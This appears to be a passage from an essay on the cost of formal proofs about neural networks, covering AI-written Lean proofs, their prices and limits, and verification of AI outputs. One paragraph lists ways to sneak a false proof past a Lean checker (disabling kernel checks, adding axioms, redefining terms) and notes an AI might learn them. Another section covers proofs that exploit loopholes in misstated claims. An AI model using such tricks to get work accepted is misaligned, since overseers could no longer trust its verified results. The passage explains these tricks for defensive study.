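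To formalize the work, someone would have to define the network and its accuracy, turn several pages of lemmas into proofs the kernel accepts, and rewrite C with exact or safely rounded arithmetic. They would do this once for all 151 networks, so the effort would add to the finding cost F. Tobler and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it. AI systems that write Lean proofs may reduce that effort.

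The computation needed for checking, K, would rise too. If exact arithmetic made C 150 times slower, as it did for Marabou's checker, the cubic proof for 20 numbers would take up to five hours to check instead of two minutes. That is still far less computation than brute force would take.

Whether formalization changes the break-even point depends on what brute force has to prove. If a proof assistant also slowed brute force by a factor of 150, brute force for four numbers would take 2.5 to 4 hours per network instead of 1 to 1.5 minutes. A month spent finding the proof would then break even after about 190 to 290 networks, instead of 29,000 to 43,000. If formalization extended that work to ten months, it would break even after about 1,900 to 2,900 networks.

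Someone satisfied with brute force in PyTorch would compare those ten months with the original 1 to 1.5 minutes per network, and would need 290,000 to 430,000 networks to break even. Unlike a proof about exact numbers, ordinary brute force accounts for every rounding error, provided it runs on the same machine and software as the network in use and these always add numbers in the same order.

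## Certificates written by AI systems

In the break-even examples so far, finding a proof takes one month of work, or ten months if somebody also formalizes it. AI systems now write Lean proofs without human help, often for a few dollars each. If they could do the same for proofs about neural networks, the finding cost F might fall to the price of some computing time.

### The case for letting an untrusted AI search

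Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, describe finding a proof as a search problem. A proof is a string of symbols, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, but a short program can check any one of them. For example, a checker for the proof language Metamath takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. AI systems already do well at searches too large to enumerate, such as those in chess and Go. A sound checker rejects false proofs whoever wrote them, so nobody has to trust the AI that searches for the proof. Under their proposal, "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker".

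*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) makes the same argument and adds that people would need to understand only the few hundred lines of the checker, not the system or the proof. It also suggests that the searching AI could be fairly harmless, because an agent that only talks to a theorem prover and adds facts to a library would learn little about the outside world and have little effect on it.

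Checking a proof takes little work only relative to the proof's length. Even a fast checker needs days for a 200-terabyte proof, such as the one for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. A better searcher may find a shorter proof if one exists.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that a statement that holds in every model of a theory has a proof, and on the fact that computers have finitely many states. For a network with finitely many inputs, running it on every input is itself a proof. But the argument puts no limit on the proof's length. For the network with a secret seed planted in its weights, brute force takes 2²⁵⁶ runs, and an AI would have to break the cryptography to find the short certificate.

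Nobody has to trust the searcher if the checker can withstand deliberate cheating. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list ways to get a bad proof past an ordinary Lean installation. A submission can switch off the kernel's checks while it compiles, add its conclusion as an axiom, or redefine a term in the theorem so that the theorem becomes trivial. They use Comparator, a program that compiles each submission in a sandbox, compares the theorem and every definition it depends on with a trusted copy, and then has the kernel recheck the whole proof from scratch. People rarely try such tricks on their own proofs, but an AI trained to get proofs accepted might learn them.

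### Proposing, checking and repairing

Suppose an attempt at a proof costs c and succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The expected total E satisfies

E = c + (1 − p)E,

because the first attempt always costs c, and with probability 1 − p the searcher is back at the start. This gives E = c/p. An attempt that costs $5 and works one time in ten costs $50 per proof on average.

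How often the checker responds can matter much more than how much compute each attempt takes. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the AI gets each step right with probability 0.1. If the checker tests only complete proofs, all ten steps are right with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so the AI needs ten billion attempts on average. If the checker tests each step as the AI writes it, the AI needs about ten tries per step, or about 100 in total.

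Tegmark and Omohundro make a similar calculation for a proof that splits into two halves of n bits each. Searching for the halves separately involves 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates, while searching for the whole proof at once involves 2²ⁿ. For n = 50, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ candidates instead of 10³⁰.

Both calculations assume that somebody already knows what the intermediate steps should establish. A proof assistant can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps prove the final result. An AI can waste effort trying to prove a false lemma, or proving a true one that the final proof doesn't need. The number of tries in a real search therefore falls between 100 and ten billion, depending on how well the AI chooses its intermediate goals.

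In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) built a simple loop of this kind around existing language models. The model edits a Lean file, and after every edit Lean returns error messages and a list of what remains to be proved. When the model submits the file, a separate program checks it against the original theorem. If the check fails, a language model summarizes the verified progress, failed approaches and useful lemmas, and the loop continues from the current file. Some successful attempts took more than 1,000 rounds, and some ran for days.

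Repairing a failed proof keeps work that a fresh attempt would throw away. h1 used DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive model with public weights, on PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition. It proved 89.0% of them in one long attempt each. Other researchers ran the same model in a more basic loop and solved 54.5% of a sample of 200 problems, even with 32 attempts at each. The two loops had different budgets, so repair may not explain the whole gap.

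Giving up at the right time also reduces the average computation needed, because failed attempts count toward that average. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) describes an agent that looks at failed attempts, estimates whether another one is worth the computation, and if not, tries a new way of breaking up the problem. On part of PutnamBench, the agent reached the same accuracy with 28.9% less computation.

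Developers can also use the checker's verdicts for training. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a scheme in which one model translates mathematics from ordinary language into formal statements, a second tries to prove them, and both learn from the proofs that the checker accepts. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to repeat what earned a reward. The checker determines the reward, so no person has to grade the attempts. If training raised the chance of getting a step right from 0.1 to 0.5, the ten-step proof would take about 1,000 complete attempts instead of ten billion, or about 20 attempts at single steps instead of 100 if the checker checked each step separately. F includes the cost of training, although a prover with many users spreads that cost over many proofs.

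Training needs some successes to start from. If p is 10⁻¹⁰, the checker rejects practically everything, and the model can learn almost nothing from rejections alone.

### What AI-written proofs cost in 2026

The price of solving PutnamBench problems fell steeply during 2026. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) reproduces the leaderboard from January, when Logical Intelligence's Aleph Prover and ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 led. Seed-Prover's developers reported a budget of ten GPU-days per problem, which *Beyond the Library* (2026) converts to about $168. Moalla and colleagues published their results at the end of October. The table also includes their result on FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral exams.

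| Prover | Problems | Solved | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | PutnamBench | 581 of 672 | about $168 |
| Aleph Prover, limit of $1,400 | PutnamBench | 668 of 672 | $68 |
| h1 with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | PutnamBench | 642 of 672 | $6.32 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | PutnamBench | 598 of 672 | $1.08 |
| h1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | FATE-X | 90 of 100 | $38 |

With the cheapest model, h1 solved slightly more PutnamBench problems than Seed-Prover for less than a hundredth of the price.

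The hardest problems cost much more than the average. Aleph Prover solved 500 problems at an average of $23 with a limit of $100 per problem, 637 at $54 with a limit of $400, and 668 at $68 with a limit of $1,400. If these averages include the failures, the first 500 solutions cost about $31 each, the next 137 about $150 each, and the last 31 about $300 each.

Proofs about programs can cost as little as proofs of the easier competition problems. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that AI agents proved every theorem in VeriContest, a benchmark for verifying Rust programs. The median proof took three minutes and cost about a dollar. The benchmark's creators had found that writing proofs was the bottleneck for leading models, but with Lean's feedback it no longer was. The researchers also verify software for customers, but they don't yet know how well the method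 works there, because they have to write those specifications from scratch, whereas the benchmark supplied them.

All these problems have known solutions or follow from a program's design. For open research questions, the cost of a solution comes mostly from failed attempts. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, describes a test of five models on 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any, settling two for $218 and $247. Its whole run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per solution.

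Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets. This raised its total to five conjectures solved for over $220,000, or about $44,000 each. Reportedly, 14 of the 192 attempts succeeded, some on the same conjecture. Those 14 cost at most about $5,400 together, so more than 97% of the spending went on failed attempts. One conjecture was solved in one of three attempts, and that attempt cost $617. Failed attempts cost about $1,200 on average, so a more realistic estimate for that proof, including the two failures, is around $3,000.

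Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", because AI companies often leave out the failed attempts and the amount of computation used. Someone who heard only about the successes would conclude that such a proof costs a few hundred dollars.

Failures also provide little evidence about whether to continue. After three in a row, the success probability could still be anywhere from zero to 63%, at 95% confidence.

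By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a set of over 700 proofs, some in Lean, that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI lists no costs or failed attempts for these solutions, so they can't be used to estimate c/p, but they show that a low score can become outdated within two months.

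### From code to trained weights

Proofs about software are long but mostly routine. Gross told Filan that the hardest part is usually finding a property that stays true each time a loop repeats, and that most of the rest is going through cases. At the usual 10 to 100 lines of proof per line of code, the 30 million lines of the Linux operating system would need 300 million to three billion lines of proof. Gross thought in early 2025 that leading models could already write most such proofs with feedback from the proof assistant, and that the remaining work was largely engineering. The VeriContest result supports this view for small programs.

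That ratio doesn't apply to a network's parameters, since one verified checker can work for every network of a given design. An AI could formalize such a checker for about the price of other verified software of the same size, though it might also have to prove standard results that Lean's library lacks. Epoch AI gives an extreme example from geometry: an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the library lacked one deep result. Anyone who needs that result later can reuse the work.

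Finding out why the network works is different because trained weights, unlike software, don't come with a design that supplies the steps of a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that good programmers always have an argument for why their code is correct. The programmers divide a large program into parts, with an argument for each part and another for the combination. A prover can use these arguments as intermediate goals. In the ten-step example, the software's design supplies the ten steps, which reduces the search to about 100 tries.

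For the networks that pick the largest of several numbers, an AI would first have to discover that attention rises steeply with the size of a number. It would then have to design a computation C that uses this fact within a limited budget, and finally write the argument Q that justifies C. Current provers have been tested on tasks like writing Q, where they are given a precise statement to prove.

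Gross sees proofs as a way to get AI systems to do the earlier work too. OpenAI once had one language model label another's neurons, but he points out that it is hard to tell how far to trust such labels. Grading proofs by their length and their bound would give an AI a target it couldn't fake. The checker for group operations already works this way, since wrong neuron labels only lower its bound.

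A bound can guide a search, but the guidance may be weak in practice. In the experiments with group operations, most networks whose bound fell short of 95% had a bound of 0%. A search that starts from poor labels may produce only bounds of 0% until it has nearly the right explanation.

Even a large fall in price would move the break-even point only slightly for these small networks. At the prices used earlier, a month of research pays for itself on a single network once its inputs have eight numbers. If an AI did the whole job for $1,000, the break-even point would fall to seven. The important questions for a large language model are whether a useful bound exists and whether an AI can find it. Success on competition problems is weak evidence about either.

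*Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, describes a network that learned to add numbers from examples. An automated tool analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that does the same thing. The researchers then used Dafny to prove that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. The proof applies only to the program and establishes nothing about the network's weights.

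The proof covers only the program, so the network may still make mistakes. Transferring the guarantee to the network would require proving that the two agree on every input, which is as hard as certifying the network directly. But the program could serve as an idealized version of the network, and a checker could try to bound how far the network departs from it, as Wu and colleagues did for group operations.

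### Proofs of the wrong statement

An AI that searches for any acceptable proof tends to find the easiest one. If the statement has a loophole, a proof that uses it is usually short, so p is high and c/p is low. A more capable AI finds these loopholes sooner.

Moalla and colleagues tested h1, an AI system, on 236 formal statements of research problems listed as open. It settled eight of them and also disproved several statements that misstated the intended problem. One of these left out a necessary condition of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago. The disproofs were short, and the maintainers of the collection have since fixed most of the errors.

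If an AI disproves a famous theorem, people will suspect that the theorem was misstated. But if a safety claim is too weak, the AI proves it as everyone hoped, so nothing alerts them to the mistake. For example, someone who means to cover all inputs between 5 and 10 might mix up the signs and write "less than 5 and greater than 10". No input satisfies both conditions, so the claim holds for every network and can be proved in a line or two.

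The same AI can look for such mistakes. A user could ask it to prove that the input set is empty, or that a network with random weights also satisfies the claim. If it succeeds at either, the statement needs fixing. These tests take little effort, but they only detect errors of a kind someone anticipated. For its benchmark, Epoch AI also had Bloom, who maintains the main catalog of Erdős problems, read every statement an AI had formalized. He could compare them with questions mathematicians had studied for decades, but nobody has a comparable reference for good behavior in a language model.

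Gross worries less about weak statements, because even a modest claim can rule out a lot. His example is the claim that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks the print button. A proof of this would also show that no attacker can run arbitrary code through the browser, since an attacker who could would be able to make it print without a click.

Gross extends the idea to language models. The claim to prove could be that a second model, asked whether an output of the first is dangerous, always answers no. This claim doesn't define safety, but Gross expects that a sufficiently short proof of it would reveal which parts of the first model matter for its behavior, and that people could learn from those parts whether the outputs are good or only look good. Filan replied that if short proofs are this powerful, he is much more pessimistic about getting any, and Gross agreed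 that the pessimism was warranted.

### Claims about the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, accepts that AI will probably help with proving theorems. He objects that most of the difficulty lies in describing the world precisely enough to state a theorem. For example, he thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it inside a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell.

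He also points to software that NASA verified for the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. The proof ruled out certain failures caused by software bugs. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, and the proof did not address the other 80%.

A commenter on Dickson's post objects that he attacks a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make. They propose, for example, a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That could mean checking each order against a list of dangerous sequences, which doesn't require simulating the body. The objection is fair, but this narrower guarantee doesn't protect against dangerous sequences that aren't on the list.

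Dalrymple and colleagues address possible errors in the world model by including them in the guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only 37% when ε is 0.001. It rises to 99.9% when ε is one in a million, but justifying such a small ε requires measurements of the world.

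Most certificates for neural networks avoid this problem because they concern only inputs and outputs. A proof that a network picks the largest number on 95% of inputs requires no physics. The problem returns when someone wants to know how useful such a proof is in practice. A collision-avoidance network may provably never give the wrong advice in a certain situation, but the aircraft can still crash if its sensors misreport the situation.

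Dickson also asks how anyone could know that a proof describes the network they are using. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't see which network is answering. Cryptographic proofs such as zkLLM's can partly answer this question, but they are slow to produce.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also says he likes formal verification but has seen many papers that substantially overstate what it can do. Dickson expected major AI support for formal verification of the most serious threats to arrive with superintelligence, if at all. That prediction has held up only partly. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs, but there is still little evidence that they can write good models and specifications.

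### Proving things about what the AI writes

Gross thinks it makes much more sense to prove things about an AI's outputs than about the AI itself. In a critical system, he would rather have a general model write a program for the task than put the model in charge. The program is a much smaller computation, so it takes less compute to run and is easier to prove things about. Gross has a commercial interest in this approach, since he was founding a startup to automate software verification when he gave the interview.

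Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with proofs attached "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. They think the strength of neural networks is learning, and that once training has discovered a good algorithm, ordinary software can run it just as efficiently. They therefore expect no loss of performance from replacing the network with software. Learning to add numbers is a very small test of that claim, and nobody has yet turned a large language model into readable code that works as well.

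Finding a proof costs much less for a program with a clear specification. If a proof costs a dollar and the program runs a million times, the proof adds a ten-thousandth of a cent to each run. If the AI writes a new program for every request, each program needs its own specification and proof.

The easiest specification to write is that a new program does exactly what an old one did. Gross suggests using it when programmers reorganize existing code, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it for when an AI translates code from C to Rust. In both cases the old program defines correct behavior, so nobody has to write a separate definition, but the new program must also reproduce any mistakes in the old one.

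Many of the jobs people want AI to do have no such specification. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "never give harmful advice" would require a very detailed model of the world and a definition of harm. Filan raised a related problem: pilots still land aircraft and controllers still direct them, presumably because nobody has written a verifiable program that does these jobs better. A messy system that nobody can prove anything about may perform better than a verifiable one. Gross replied that he might be failing to imagine how powerful future proof-writing systems will be, but he agreed that the target is hard, because those systems would have to understand both how to do the job and why doing it that way is safe.

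When only a neural network can do the job, Gross would fine-tune and simplify it, work out how it operates, and then have an AI write a new system from scratch on the same principles. He advises against deploying the original network and then trying to prove something about it. Any proof would cover the new system, so the developer would have to deploy that one and accept the loss of any abilities that didn't survive the rewrite.
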